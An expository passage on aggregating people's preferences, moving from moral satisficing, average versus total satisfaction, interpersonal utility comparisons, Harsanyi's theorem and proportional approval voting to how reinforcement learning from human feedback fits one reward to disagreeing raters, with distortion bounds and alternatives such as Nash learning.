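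Douglas Portmore's rule for moral choice, which *Accommodating Options* discusses, also requires only that an option be unbeaten, but it uses two rankings. An act is permissible unless some alternative is both morally better and better all things considered. This leaves room for self-interest, because a morally better act may be so bad for the agent that it isn't better overall. Portmore also holds that an agent's own interests give her only non-moral reasons. *Accommodating Options* objects with the case of a windfall that would bring 100 units of happiness to its finder or 10 to someone else. If neither has a prior claim and both are equally well off, it seems morally best for the finder to keep it, not merely permissible.

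Ben could fairly complain if the council built the garden and told him only that no plan was better. This would mean that nobody could say whether Ana's gain justified his loss, and the same was true of plan Z, which would have given him his parking space. It is reasonable to choose either plan when they can't be compared, but that doesn't settle how the council should decide between them, or whether it owes something to the neighbours who lose.

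Looking for an unbeaten option also fails when there is always a better one, as there is for the woman who may name any whole number and have that many desires satisfied. Some philosophers conclude that any choice she makes is irrational. Many others think she may reasonably pick a very high number and stop. If they are right, Slote's claim is true at least in this case, since she knowingly takes less than she could have had.

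## Dividing satisfaction among several people

A council that chooses by pooled average builds the garden, which satisfies six of the ten desires, all six Ana's. It could instead calculate the share of each neighbour's desires that a plan satisfies, then average the three shares. Plan Y ranks first on that measure because it gives two of the three people everything they want.

### Counting desires or counting people

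| Plan | Ana's share | Ben's share | Cleo's share | Average across people | Pooled average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.6 |
| Y | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.4 |
| Z | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Within one fixed pool, the total and the average agree. But when each person has a separate average, the divisor can differ between people. The council divides Ana's satisfied desires by six but Ben's and Cleo's by two, so it counts Cleo's swing three times as much as Ana's pond. If it averaged the neighbours' totals instead of their shares, X would score 2, Z 1.67 and Y 1.33, and X would win again. So the total and the average can disagree even though nobody gains or loses a desire. They would agree if all three neighbours had the same total weight of desires.

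Satisfaction approval voting works like the average across people. Each voter has one point and divides it equally among the candidates he or she approves. *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* (2020) gives an example with a single seat. One voter approves only candidate a, while three voters all approve b, c, d and e. Candidate a gets a full point and each of the others gets 3/4, so a wins with one supporter against three. This seems unfair to the three voters, who would have been content with any of their four candidates. The rule counts their votes as if they wanted all four at once. Ana does want all six of her things, so the same objection doesn't quite apply to her.

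Ana can make a different argument. If a pond would do her as much good as a workshop would do Ben, it is odd for the pond to count for less merely because she also wants beehives. Ben can reply that three people share the plot, and nobody should get a bigger part of it by wanting more. Ana's argument is better if satisfied desires measure how much good a plan does, but Ben's is better if desires are claims on something that belongs to all three equally.

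The average across people also gives great influence to anyone who wants very little. Suppose Dev moves in next door, and his only desire about the plot, of strength 0.1, is that nobody park a van there. His share is 1 under plan X and 0 under Y and Z, so X and Y now tie at 0.5. Dev's faint wish counts as much as everything Ana wants. In the pooled average, it would raise X's score only from 0.6 to 0.604.

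Both rules give people a reason to misstate their wishes. People gain by listing more wishes under the pooled average, but can gain by listing fewer under the average across people. If Ana left the greenhouse, the beehives and the pond off her list, Plan Z would give her everything on it, and the plan's score under the second rule would rise to 0.67, level with Y. The score would rise just as much if somebody persuaded her to give up those three wishes.

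### Comparing one person with another

The council can use either average only if it can compare what one neighbour gains with what another loses. So far it could do so because of the stipulation that all ten desires are equally strong. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, distinguish two kinds of comparison that the stipulation covers. A level comparison concerns whether one person is better off in one situation than another person is in some other situation. A unit comparison concerns whether one person's gain is larger than another's. For example, a donor who gives five dollars towards a mosquito net loses far less than a child in a malarial region can expect to gain. Greaves and Lederman think there plainly are such facts, and that any sane approach to large-scale policy relies on some of them.

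Preferences alone don't seem to determine how strongly one person wants something compared with another. Pruss (2025) imagines two people who can each have a brownie or ice cream, and who both prefer the brownie. Their preferences are the same, though one might crave the brownie and the other hardly care. Preferences also have no zero point. Adding the same amount to all of a person's utilities leaves her preferences unchanged but can turn a negative score into a positive one.

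The zero–one rule puts everyone's preferences on a common scale by scoring each person's most preferred outcome 1 and least preferred outcome 0. *The impossibility of interpersonal utility comparisons* sets out the philosopher Daniel Hausman's argument for the rule. Someone at the bottom of her ranking has no satisfied preferences, so nobody can have fewer. Suppose Jill's preferences became identical to Ira's while her welfare stayed the same. If the bottom of her old ranking and the bottom of his stood for different levels of welfare, her welfare would both have changed and not have changed. The same reasoning applies to the top. Under this rule, the ends of the scale are the best and worst outcomes the person has conceived of, which may be far outside the available options.

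A common objection to the zero–one rule is that merely imagining something better lowers a person's scores. The neighbours' shares are what the rule would give if none of them could imagine anything better than their favourite plan or worse than their least favourite. Suppose Ben starts to imagine a heated garage, which he would prefer to plan Y by as much as he prefers Y to X. His score for Y falls to 0.5 and his score for Z to 0.25. If Cleo similarly imagines a playground, all three plans tie, with an average of 0.33. Ben and Cleo lose their lead even though they want the parking space and the swing as much as before.

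Without some such rule, a sum of preferences has no definite meaning. Oesterheld (2018), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, makes this unusually clear by writing out a complete formula. He models the world as a cellular automaton, a set of cells that change state step by step according to fixed rules. Nobody tells the observer which patterns of cells are agents or what they want. For each pattern, an observer uses Bayes' theorem to work out how probable each possible utility function is as the pattern's goal. A goal becomes more probable if the pattern serves it unusually well, and less probable if it takes a long description. The pattern's welfare is the sum over all utility functions u of

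P(u | pattern) × u(history of the world),

and the best history has the greatest total welfare over all patterns at all times. Patterns without real goals should mostly get constant utility functions, which make no difference to any choice.

Oesterheld acknowledges setting the comparison problem aside. The functions u and 2u represent the same preferences, but 2u counts for twice as much in the sum. He mentions restricting all utilities to a range such as 0 to 1. The formula does settle the scale in a way, but on a poor basis, because the relative probabilities of u and 2u depend only on the observer's prior assumptions, such as how many symbols it takes to write each function down. An agent that maximises u behaves exactly like one that maximises 2u, so an observer can't tell from behaviour which function the agent has.

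Barrett (2019), in *Interpersonal comparisons with preferences and desires*, concludes that theories of welfare should use desires instead of preferences. A desire has a strength of its own, and a natural zero where a person doesn't want the thing at all. He thinks we can already make a limited range of objective comparisons between people's desires, and is optimistic about extending it. But the usual definition of strength applies only within one person. Williams (2023), in *Affect, Desire and Interpretation*, looks for a common basis in how things feel, by including pleasant and unpleasant feelings among the facts that determine what someone desires. That may work for cravings, but it is less promising for a parent in a low mood, who feels little but wants her child to do well as much as ever.

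Another approach still relies on preferences but widens what they are about. Makena prefers meat to fish, and Laurence prefers fish to meat. Each may also have a preference between eating meat as Makena, with her tastes, and eating fish as Laurence, with his. Philosophers call these extended preferences. A single ordering of this kind compares the situations of different people, which ordinary preferences do not. Greaves and Lederman don't think the objection that Makena couldn't possibly be Laurence is fatal. We understand what it means to say that John would prefer being Queen Victoria to being Spartacus.

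Harsanyi thought that, ultimately, everyone has the same extended preferences. If people's extended preferences differ, someone has to combine them. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Aggregating extended preferences*, examine a rule under which one situation is at least as good as another only if everyone's extended preferences agree. Given how much people differ, hardly any two situations would be comparable. Rules that allow more comparisons face a variant of Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem about combining rankings. To avoid this, Greaves and Lederman suggest letting the comparison of two situations depend on how people rank other situations.

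Even so, they doubt that extended preferences can provide comparisons of well-being between people. If Ana and Cleo would both rather be Ben with a lawn than Ben with a parking space, the combined ordering may imply that the lawn is better for Ben, although he wants the parking space. Avoiding such results means either leaving a great many comparisons open or giving up any clear account of how particular preferences make one life better than another. Broome (1998), in *Extended preferences*, rejects the approach entirely. He argues that nobody can derive comparisons between people from preferences, and that this refutes the view that information about well-being can come only from preferences.

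### What Harsanyi's theorem proves

On Harsanyi's assumptions, the council must rank plans by a weighted sum of the neighbours' utilities. The council is indifferent whenever all three neighbours are, so its score for any plan or gamble can depend only on the neighbours' three expected utilities. If the council mixes two gambles half and half, each neighbour's expected utility is midway between their expected utilities for the two gambles. By the axioms of expected utility, the council's score must be midway too, and mixtures in other proportions work the same way. Only a weighted sum, possibly with a constant added, has this property.

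Harsanyi's theorem does not specify the weights. The pooled average gives Ana's share a weight of 0.6 and the other two 0.2 each, while the average across people gives each share a weight of 1/3. Both have the form the theorem requires, but they lead to different choices of plan. The weights can also be zero or negative, so a council that counted Ben's satisfaction against a plan could satisfy all the assumptions.

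d'Aspremont and Mongin (2008), in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, show which further conditions exclude such results. If the council must prefer any change that is better for somebody and worse for nobody, all the weights are positive. If swapping the utilities of two people never makes a state better or worse, the weights are equal. But the swap makes sense only if a number means the same for both people. When the neighbours' utilities are shares, equal weights lead to plan Y. When their utilities are numbers of satisfied desires, equal weights lead to plan X. The condition doesn't help anyone to choose between these scales, because it applies only after someone has chosen.

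Amartya Sen also objected that Harsanyi's weights depend on the particular utilities being added. A utilitarian fixes the weights in advance, usually at 1 for everybody, and doesn't revise them when people's tastes change. Mongin (1994) answers this in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* by proving a version of the theorem in which the same weights apply whatever utilities people have.

Sen and John Weymark share a deeper objection, about what the council is adding up. According to *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* (Greaves, 2017), they accept that Harsanyi may have shown that overall good is a sum of utilities in the technical sense, the numbers that represent choices under risk, but deny that he connected these numbers with well-being. Suppose Ben's real levels of well-being under X, Z and Y are 0, 1 and 4. Because he dislikes risk, he is indifferent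 between Z and an even chance of X or Y, so his technical utilities are 0, 0.5 and 1. Moving from Z to Y does him three times as much good as moving from X to Z, but a sum of utilities counts the two moves equally.

A defender of Harsanyi can ask what, apart from Ben's choices, would show that his well-being is 4 under plan Y. If risky choices are the best measure we have, it is natural to let them define amounts of well-being. Broome and Greaves have defended doing so. Someone who thinks, as Barrett does, that desires have strengths of their own can reply that those strengths are another measure and might not match the one based on choices.

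Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, defend Harsanyi differently. They start with a utilitarian ranking of riskless options by the sum of people's utilities and show that anyone who meets the theorem's conditions must rank social states by a weighted version of that sum. This makes the theorem relevant to utilitarianism, though the weights still need a separate argument. In a passage Mongin quotes, Broome says that it would be "remarkable if a formal argument could establish a moral theory", and that this one does not.

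A proposal known as aggregative principles is meant to work without a formula for social welfare. The council asks what a self-interested person would choose if he had to face everybody's outcomes himself, either by living all the lives one after another or by having an equal chance of living each. If he maximises expected utility, having an equal chance of each life leads him to maximise average utility. Living all the lives leads him to maximise total utility, provided that the value of several lives in a row is the sum of their separate values. Real people don't quite fit either description. They care about the order of events, and they value a second reading of the same novel less than the first. With an equal chance of being each neighbour, a person who maximised his expected share would choose plan Y, but a cautious one might well choose Z, which guarantees him half. He would also have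 to compare being Ana in her garden with being Ben with his van, which raises the same problem as extended preferences.

### Looking at who gets what

No weighted sum of the shares makes plan Z the single best option, but several other rules do.

| Rule | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest share | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Product of the three shares | 0 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Sum of their square roots | 1 | 2 | 2.12 |

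The first rule, which economists call maximin, ranks plans only by the share of the person who gets least. Suppose the town had also approved a plan V, with the vegetable beds and fruit trees as well as everything Ben and Cleo want. Ana's share would be 1/3 and the others' would each be 1. Under maximin, the council would still choose Z, which gives Ana 1/2, although satisfying one more of her desires would mean frustrating one of Ben's and one of Cleo's. V scores higher than Z on both the product of the shares (0.33 to 0.125) and the sum of their square roots (2.58 to 2.12).

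A voting rule called minimax approval voting goes further in the same direction. It measures each voter's distance from the result by counting the approved candidates who lose and the winners the voter didn't approve. It then makes the largest distance as small as possible. *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* describes an election for one seat in which 99 voters approve only a, and one voter approves b and c. Electing a leaves the lone voter at a distance of 3, while electing b or c leaves nobody at more than 2, so b or c wins. The rule can even fail to elect a candidate whom everybody approves. If the lone voter approves a, b and c, that voter's distance is 2 whoever wins, and all three candidates tie.

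A natural fix is to break ties by comparing the next-worst-off person under each option, and so on. This rule selects the unanimous choice. If Z were unavailable, the rule would also lead the council to prefer Y to X, since Y leaves one neighbour with nothing and X leaves two.

Multiplying the scores lets the council rank the plans without knowing how strong Ben's desires are compared with Ana's, which no sum of shares, with or without square roots, allows. If Ben's desires were twice as strong as everybody else's, doubling his scores would double every plan's product and leave the order unchanged. But the council does need to know what counts as zero for each person. A plan's product is also zero if anyone's score is zero, so one neighbour whom no plan can satisfy would make every plan score zero.

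The results depend heavily on the baseline from which the council measures satisfaction. The neighbours presumably have lives away from the plot, and the results change if those lives are worth 2 to each neighbour, on a scale where full satisfaction about the plot is worth 1.

| Rule, with 2 added to each person's score | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Product | 12 | 18 | 15.6 |
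| Sum of square roots | 4.56 | 4.88 | 4.74 |

The last two rules now choose Y, because both give extra weight to people who have little, and on the new scale nobody does. The council therefore has to decide whether it wants to share out this plot fairly or to make the neighbours' whole lives go fairly, and Z may be right only for the first aim. Z's win on the plot also depends on the choice of the square root. If the council raises each share on the plot to a power p and adds the results, Z beats Y only when p is below about 0.58, so Z wins rather narrowly with the square root, where p is 0.5.

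### A coin toss between X and Y

If the neighbours care only about their expected shares, Harsanyi's theorem requires the council to be indifferent between plan Z and a fair coin toss between X and Y. Many people would disagree, because the toss will leave somebody with nothing.

The economist Peter Diamond raised a different objection in 1967, which Mongin identifies as the start of the debate about utilitarianism and distribution. Suppose the town has one spare parking permit, and Ana and Ben want it equally. Giving it to Ana is as good as giving it to Ben. The independence axiom implies that exchanging one of these outcomes for the other in half of the cases can't make things better or worse, so a coin toss is no better than handing the permit to Ana. But the toss seems fairer, since it gives Ben a chance. Diamond concluded that a society's preferences need not satisfy independence, even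 if each person's do.

One of the two complaints is that a toss is worse than an equal division, and the other is that a toss is better than an outright gift. The square-root rule can reflect either complaint, depending on when the council takes the roots.

| Option | Roots of the expected shares | Expected sum of the roots |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 1 |
| Y | 2 | 2 |
| Coin toss between X and Y | 2.12 | 1.5 |
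| Z | 2.12 | 2.12 |

The middle column is based on people's chances. Consistent with Diamond's view, tossing a coin for the permit scores 1.41 and giving it to one person scores 1, but the toss for the plot and plan Z score the same. The last column is based on results. Plan Z scores well above the toss for the plot, but tossing a coin for the permit scores no higher than giving it to one person.

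Defenders of Harsanyi can reply to Diamond that fairness is part of the outcome. Losing a fair toss is different from being passed over, so "Ana gets the permit" describes two outcomes, and independence doesn't require the council to treat them alike. This is plausible, and if Ben wants to be treated fairly, that desire belongs on his list anyway. But if the council may count any difference it likes as part of the outcome, independence never rules anything out.

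Another reply is that coin tosses are useful only for indirect reasons, such as stopping the clerk from favouring a friend and making losers less resentful. To test this, one can imagine that everybody knows the clerk is impartial and that Ben never learns how the clerk decided. Some people still feel that Ben should have had a chance.

Preferring a toss to a gift could also, in practice, stop the clerk from ever handing over the permit. Suppose the coin has landed in Ana's favour. The clerk now has to choose between giving her the permit and tossing again, and if a toss was better than a gift before, it seems to be better now. The obvious answer, and a good one, is that Ben has already had his chance, but it requires the council to remember past chances as well as past results.

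Looking only at results also has a drawback. Imagine a coin toss between two other plans, one giving Ana everything she wants and the others a tenth of what they want, and one giving Ana a tenth and the others everything. Each neighbour's expected share is 0.55. If the neighbours care only about their own expected shares, all three prefer the toss to Z. But the expected sum of the roots is 1.97 for the toss and 2.12 for Z, so the council would choose Z against the wishes of all three. It could say that it was protecting whoever lost, but the potential losers know the odds and still want the toss.

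### Ten seats for two blocs

When a group has many things to choose, as in electing a committee, it can often partly satisfy everybody without tossing a coin. Suppose 100 voters elect ten members. A bloc of 60 voters approves ten candidates, and the other 40 voters approve ten others. If the ten candidates with the most approvals win, the larger bloc gets every seat. The average voter then has six approved winners, but voters in the minority have none. Splitting the seats six to four gives each minority voter four approved winners and lowers the average to 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 4 = 5.2.

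Proportional approval voting, or PAV, reaches this split by giving each further winner less weight. A voter with j approved winners adds

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/j

to a committee's score, and the committee with the highest score wins. The larger bloc's sixth seat adds 60/6 = 10, and its seventh would add only 60/7, or 8.6. The minority's fourth seat adds 40/4 = 10, so it is worth more than a seventh for the majority. Altogether, the split of six to four scores 230.3, while ten seats for the majority score 175.7. Skowron (2018), in *Proportionality Degree of Multiwinner Rules*, gives a similar example, in which blocs of 60, 30 and 10 voters should get six seats, three and one.

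Under the same formula, plan Z scores highest for the plot, with 3.83 against 3 for Y and 2.45 for X. This partly answers the question of whether wanting more should bring more say. Each additional desire of Ana's that a plan satisfies raises its score, but by less than the one before, and desires it doesn't satisfy have no effect. Ana therefore neither gains nor loses by mentioning a pond that she won't get.

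Real voters rarely form such tidy blocs. Their tastes overlap, so researchers ask what a rule guarantees to any group that is large enough and agrees on enough candidates. With n voters and k seats, a group is ℓ-cohesive if it contains at least ℓ × n/k voters and they all approve at least ℓ of the same candidates. Such a group seems entitled to about ℓ seats. *Optimal Average Satisfaction and Extended Justified Representation in Polynomial Time* (Skowron, Lackner and colleagues, 2017) proves that under PAV the group's members have more than ℓ − 1 approved winners on average. The bloc of 40 is 4-cohesive, so its members would average more than three approved winners even if the other 60 voters changed their ballots.

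The proof works by swapping one winner for another candidate. Suppose a group's average were ℓ − 1 or less. Then at least one candidate whom they all approve has lost. Adding this candidate would raise the score by at least the size of the group divided by ℓ, which is at least n/k. One of the k current winners must then be dropped. A voter with j approved winners loses 1/j if one of them is removed, so each voter's losses across all the possible removals add up to at most 1, and all the voters' losses add up to at most n. There must therefore be a winner whose removal lowers the score by at most n/k. The drop is in fact slightly smaller, because adding the new member makes the group's other winners less valuable to them. The swap would therefore raise the score, which is impossible because PAV chose the committee with the highest score, so the group's average must be above ℓ − 1.

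No rule can guarantee an average satisfaction that exceeds ℓ − 1 by a fixed amount. Skowron and colleagues show this with twelve voters, three seats and four candidates arranged in a ring. Each candidate has two supporters who approve nobody else, one who also approves the neighbour on the left, and one who also approves the neighbour on the right. Four supporters are enough for one seat, but one candidate has to lose, and that candidate's supporters then approve half a winner each on average. In larger rings, this average falls towards zero.

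Finding the best committee under PAV is NP-hard. Skowron and colleagues avoid this by starting with any committee and making swaps as long as each one raises the score by at least n/k². This stops after a manageable number of swaps, and the resulting committee has the same guarantee as the best one because the proof only requires that no big improvement remains. Adding members one at a time, always choosing the one who raises the score most, is simpler but has a weaker guarantee, which Skowron puts at roughly 0.7ℓ − 1 for committees of up to 200 members.

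Another option, the method of equal shares, gives each voter a budget of k/n to spend on candidates, who cost 1 each. With 100 voters and ten seats, the bloc of 60 can afford six candidates and the bloc of 40 can afford four. This is easier to explain to the losers than a sum of fractions, but *Approval-Based Voting with Mixed Goods* (2022) reports that its guarantee is about half as strong. The paper also extends PAV to things that come in any amount, such as the area of a lawn, and proves that a suitably cohesive group still averages more than ℓ − 1, even when ℓ is not a whole number.

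The guarantee is weaker when voters can also vote against candidates. *Proportional Committee Elections with Positive and Negative Votes* (2025) considers such elections, where voters also gain satisfaction when candidates they oppose are kept out. In one family of elections, a version of PAV leaves a group almost 1.5 short of the satisfaction its size and agreement entitle it to, whereas the shortfall is always less than 1 when voters can only approve candidates.

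Proportionality also reduces the total number of approvals. The six-to-four split preserves 87 per cent of the largest possible total, but Skowron shows that in the worst elections PAV preserves a fraction that shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. Letting the weights fall more slowly reduces the loss. With weights of 1, 1/√2, 1/√3 and so on, the two blocs get seven seats and three, and the average rises to 5.4.

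All these guarantees concern a group's average, which can hide inequality just as the pooled average did. In the ring of twelve voters, two of the losing candidate's four supporters have one approved winner each, and the other two have none. *Proportional Justified Representation* (2016) shows that if a rule always gives at least one member of every ℓ-cohesive group ℓ approved winners, it also gives the group an average of at least (ℓ − 1)/2. PAV also meets this requirement, but members with no approved winners may still be dissatisfied even if their group is well represented.

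## Learning one reward from people who disagree

Proportional approval voting needs a full list of the candidates each voter approves, whereas companies that train language models usually ask people only which of two answers to the same prompt they prefer. The companies fit a single reward function to a large number of these choices from many people, then train the model to score highly on it. Computer scientists call this reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reward hypothesis holds that a single number can express a goal, but the people making these choices have different goals, so the fitting method partly determines whose goals the model serves.

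### Fitting a reward to choices

The usual method relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, analyse in detail. Each answer a has a reward r(a), and the probability that someone picks a over b is

e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)).

Only the difference between the two rewards matters. If the rewards are equal, each answer wins half the time. If a's reward is higher by 1, a wins 73 per cent of the time, and if it is higher by 3, a wins 95 per cent of the time.

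Fitting the model means finding the rewards that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If 100 people compare two answers and 70 pick the first, the best fit gives the first answer a reward 0.85 higher than the second, because under the model that difference corresponds to a 70 per cent chance of being picked. In practice a neural network calculates the reward from the text, so it can also score answers that nobody has compared.

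Training then changes the language model so as to maximise

expected reward − λ × (divergence from the starting model).

The divergence is zero if training leaves every answer's probability unchanged, and it grows as the new probabilities move away from the old ones. Without this penalty, the model would always give the answer with the highest reward, even if that answer was strange text that the reward function scored wrongly. The best trade-off multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/λ) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

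The size of λ therefore affects how often the minority gets the answer it prefers. Suppose the model gave the two answers equally often before training. If λ is 1, the trained model gives the first answer 70 per cent of the time, which is how often people preferred it. If λ is 0.1, it gives the first answer nearly every time, and the 30 people who preferred the second almost never see it.

The Bradley–Terry model describes one person who makes random errors. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) call this person a "mythical user" in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. The formula gives the same result whether 30 out of 100 people firmly prefer the second of two answers or one person picks it by mistake 30 per cent of the time.

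### A cycle that looks like a tie

Suppose three groups of equal size compare answers A, B and C. One group ranks them A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and the third ranks them C, A, B. Each group's ranking is coherent, but two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

No set of scores can reproduce these majorities, because they form a cycle. If people compare all three pairs equally often, each answer wins two thirds of its comparisons with one rival and one third with the other. The best fit gives all three answers the same reward and predicts that each will win half the time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls this a decisive disadvantage of such models, because they impose transitivity on feedback that may not be transitive.

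A tie is reasonable here, because the three rankings are symmetrical and give no reason to favour any answer. But the rewards would be the same if everyone were indifferent among the three answers, and in both cases training would leave the model unchanged. Nobody could tell from the rewards alone that every answer badly disappoints a third of the people.

The tie also depends on which pairs people compare. If nobody compares C with A, the best fit puts A 0.69 above B and B 0.69 above C. It predicts that A would beat C by four to one, although C would beat A by two to one. Leaving out a different pair would rank a different answer first.

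### A small preference against a large one

A reward learned from comparisons can fail to reflect how strongly people prefer an answer, even with only two answers and no cycle. Suppose 55 per cent of people prefer A to B by 0.1, and 45 per cent prefer B to A by 1. If everyone always picks the answer they prefer, A wins 55 per cent of comparisons and gets the higher reward. But B gives more satisfaction on average (0.45 × 1 = 0.45, against 0.55 × 0.1 = 0.055 for A), if we count each person's less preferred answer as zero and assume that strengths are comparable between people.

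Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a more realistic case. A company trains a chatbot to help school students apply to college, and most of its customers come from well-off families. These customers slightly prefer answers that don't discuss the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Most users gain a little, but poorer students lose information they need to work out how to pay for college.

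Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if people choose without error and the data do not show how they differ, no method can always rank options correctly by average satisfaction, even from unlimited comparisons. In the example, the split would still be 55–45 if the two groups swapped how strongly they held their preferences.

Oddly, errors help. Suppose each person has a Bradley–Terry model of their own, and picks A over B with probability

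1 / (1 + e^(−β × d)),

where d is how much more they value A, and β measures how reliably people pick what they prefer. If β is 4.6, someone picks an answer worth 1 over a worthless one 99 per cent of the time. But the people who prefer A by only 0.1 pick it just 61 per cent of the time, so their choices largely cancel out. B then wins 66 per cent of all comparisons and gets the higher reward. A wins more than half only if β is above about 23, at which point people with the slight preference for A act on it at least ten times in eleven.

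Inferring the strength of a preference from errors works only if people make errors because they care little. Someone who cares a lot may still pick the wrong answer because both answers are long and technical, and her errors would make her preference look weak.

### RLHF as a Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that when people differ in ways the data do not record, the fitted reward ranks answers by their Borda count, which is an answer's average win rate against the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward function flexible enough to give any answer any score. They also add a small penalty for large rewards to guarantee a single best fit.

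If we ignore the penalty, the number of wins the model predicts for each answer at the best fit equals the number it actually had. If one answer has a higher reward than another, the model predicts more wins for it, so it must have won more.

The three neighbours can compare their plans in the same way. Ana ranks them X, Z, Y, while Ben and Cleo rank them Y, Z, X. Plan Y wins two thirds of its comparisons, Z half and X one third, so Y gets the highest reward and Ana gets nothing she wants. Ana could improve her position by falsely claiming to prefer Z to X, because Z would then also win two thirds of its comparisons and tie with Y. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that people who rate answers for a company have the same kind of incentive to lie.

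A Borda count can also reject an answer that beats every other in a head-to-head vote. Suppose 60 people rank three answers A, B, C and 40 rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others by 60 to 40, but B beats C by 100 to 0, so B's average win rate is 70 per cent and A's is 60. Without C, A would have had the higher reward. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known faults of Borda counts that RLHF inherits.

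Whether B is the wrong choice depends on how much people value each answer. B is nobody's last choice, whereas A is the last choice of 40 people, so B could easily give more satisfaction than A. But suppose the 60 value A at 1, B at 0.1 and C at 0, while the 40 value B at 0.2, C at 0.1 and A at 0. A's average is then 0.6 and B's is 0.14. In every pair, the majority prefers the answer with the higher average, yet the fitted reward still puts B first.

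Borda counts and average satisfaction agree if the differences between each person's value for an answer and the average value are independent across answers and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every answer. This is plausible for small random differences in taste, but it fails in the Pell Grant case because the value of reading about the grant varies much more between students than the value of reading about essay deadlines.

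### How much satisfaction is lost

Gölz and colleagues calculate how badly a trained model can serve people on average. They assume that each person values every answer at somewhere between 0 and 1 and compares answers according to their own Bradley–Terry model, with the same β for everyone. They define a method's distortion as the highest average satisfaction any model could provide divided by the average satisfaction the trained model provides, in the worst case and with unlimited data. A distortion of 2 means people may get only half the average satisfaction that was possible.

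If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

when there are many possible answers. The upper limit that Gölz and colleagues prove for RLHF without a penalty for leaving the starting model is the square of this number.

| β | How often a person picks an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Best possible guarantee | Upper limit for RLHF |
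|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 2.34 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

The guarantees get worse as β rises because people make fewer errors, and errors are the only evidence of how much they care.

To see why some loss is unavoidable, suppose β is 4.6 and 19 per cent of people value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0. The other 81 per cent value the special answer at 0 and all the others at 0.1. The minority nearly always picks the special answer and the majority picks it 39 per cent of the time, so the special answer wins about half of its comparisons. The other answers also win half of their comparisons with one another. The choices therefore look like coin tosses, and no method can find the special answer from them, although its average satisfaction is 0.19 and that of each other answer is only 0.08.

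Seeing several choices from each person might reveal the minority, because the same people would keep picking the special answer. But Gölz and colleagues show that the bound still applies to any method, including the Borda count, that rarely picks an answer that loses to every other.

RLHF can do much worse when the model has to stay near its starting point. Gölz and colleagues construct a case with three answers. Most people value c at 1, a slightly and b not at all, while a tiny minority values only b. Almost all the comparisons involve c, and b loses to c slightly less often than a does, so b gets a higher reward than a. Answer c has the highest reward, but the starting model almost never gives it, and the limit on divergence keeps it that way. Training therefore moves the model from a to b, which hardly anybody wants. In cases like this, the distortion grows exponentially with β. If the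 pairs are not drawn independently, it can be unbounded.

This example depends on people comparing answers that the model would rarely give. Companies often collect comparisons of the model's own answers, and it is not yet known how large the distortion can be when the pairs come from the starting model. The results are also about worst cases, and they treat each prompt as a separate vote on a fixed list of answers. A real reward function generalises from one prompt to another, which may reduce these losses or add new ones.

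### Recording the disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a range of possible rewards for each answer instead of a single number. An answer that some people love and others hate gets a wide range. A company can look for such answers before it releases a model, or avoid them by scoring each answer near the bottom of its range.

They tested this on a public dataset in which some raters chose the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. They checked how often each fitted reward favoured a harmful answer to a "jailbreak", a prompt designed to trick a model into misbehaving.

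| Fitted reward | Favoured the harmful answer | Agreed with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Single number, helpfulness choices only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single number, harmlessness choices only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single number, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range, both, scored by its middle | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range, both, scored near the bottom | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Scoring answers by a value near the bottom of the range roughly halved the rate at which the reward favoured harmful answers, but lowered helpfulness by two percentage points. Scoring by the middle of the range was worse than using a single number. The conflict was between two sets of instructions to raters rather than between people who wanted different things.

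The ranges come from the same choices, so they can't add information about how strongly people hold their preferences if the choices lack it. In the 55–45 example, any pair of ranges that predicts 55 per cent for A fits the choices equally well, whether or not B matters ten times as much to the people who want it as A does to the people who want A.

### Playing answers against each other

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) uses no rewards and instead treats training as a game between two language models. Each gives an answer, a person picks one, and a model's score is its probability of winning minus its probability of losing. The aim is to find a model that no rival within the permitted distance of the starting model can beat on average. Without that limit, this is the same as a voting rule called maximal lotteries.

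For the cycle among A, B and C, the solution is to give each answer a third of the time, so each person gets their favourite, second choice and last choice equally often. Any model that favoured one answer would lose to a rival that gave the answer that beats it. A language model answers many prompts, so a user's luck is likely to even out, as it would for the neighbours if the town drew a new plan every year.

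Gölz and colleagues prove that this method achieves the best possible guarantee, however far the model may move and whichever pairs people compare. A model that no rival can beat must win at least half of its comparisons with the model that would give the highest average satisfaction. If people make errors in the assumed way, they would pick its answers that often only if those answers gave a reasonable share of that average. With β at 4.6, the method guarantees 43 per cent of the highest average satisfaction, while RLHF can guarantee at most 18 per cent.

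The method still doesn't protect minorities. In the 55–45 example without errors, A beats every lottery that sometimes gives B, so the model always gives A. When the neighbours compare their plans, Y beats both X and Z by two to one, and Ana again gets nothing.

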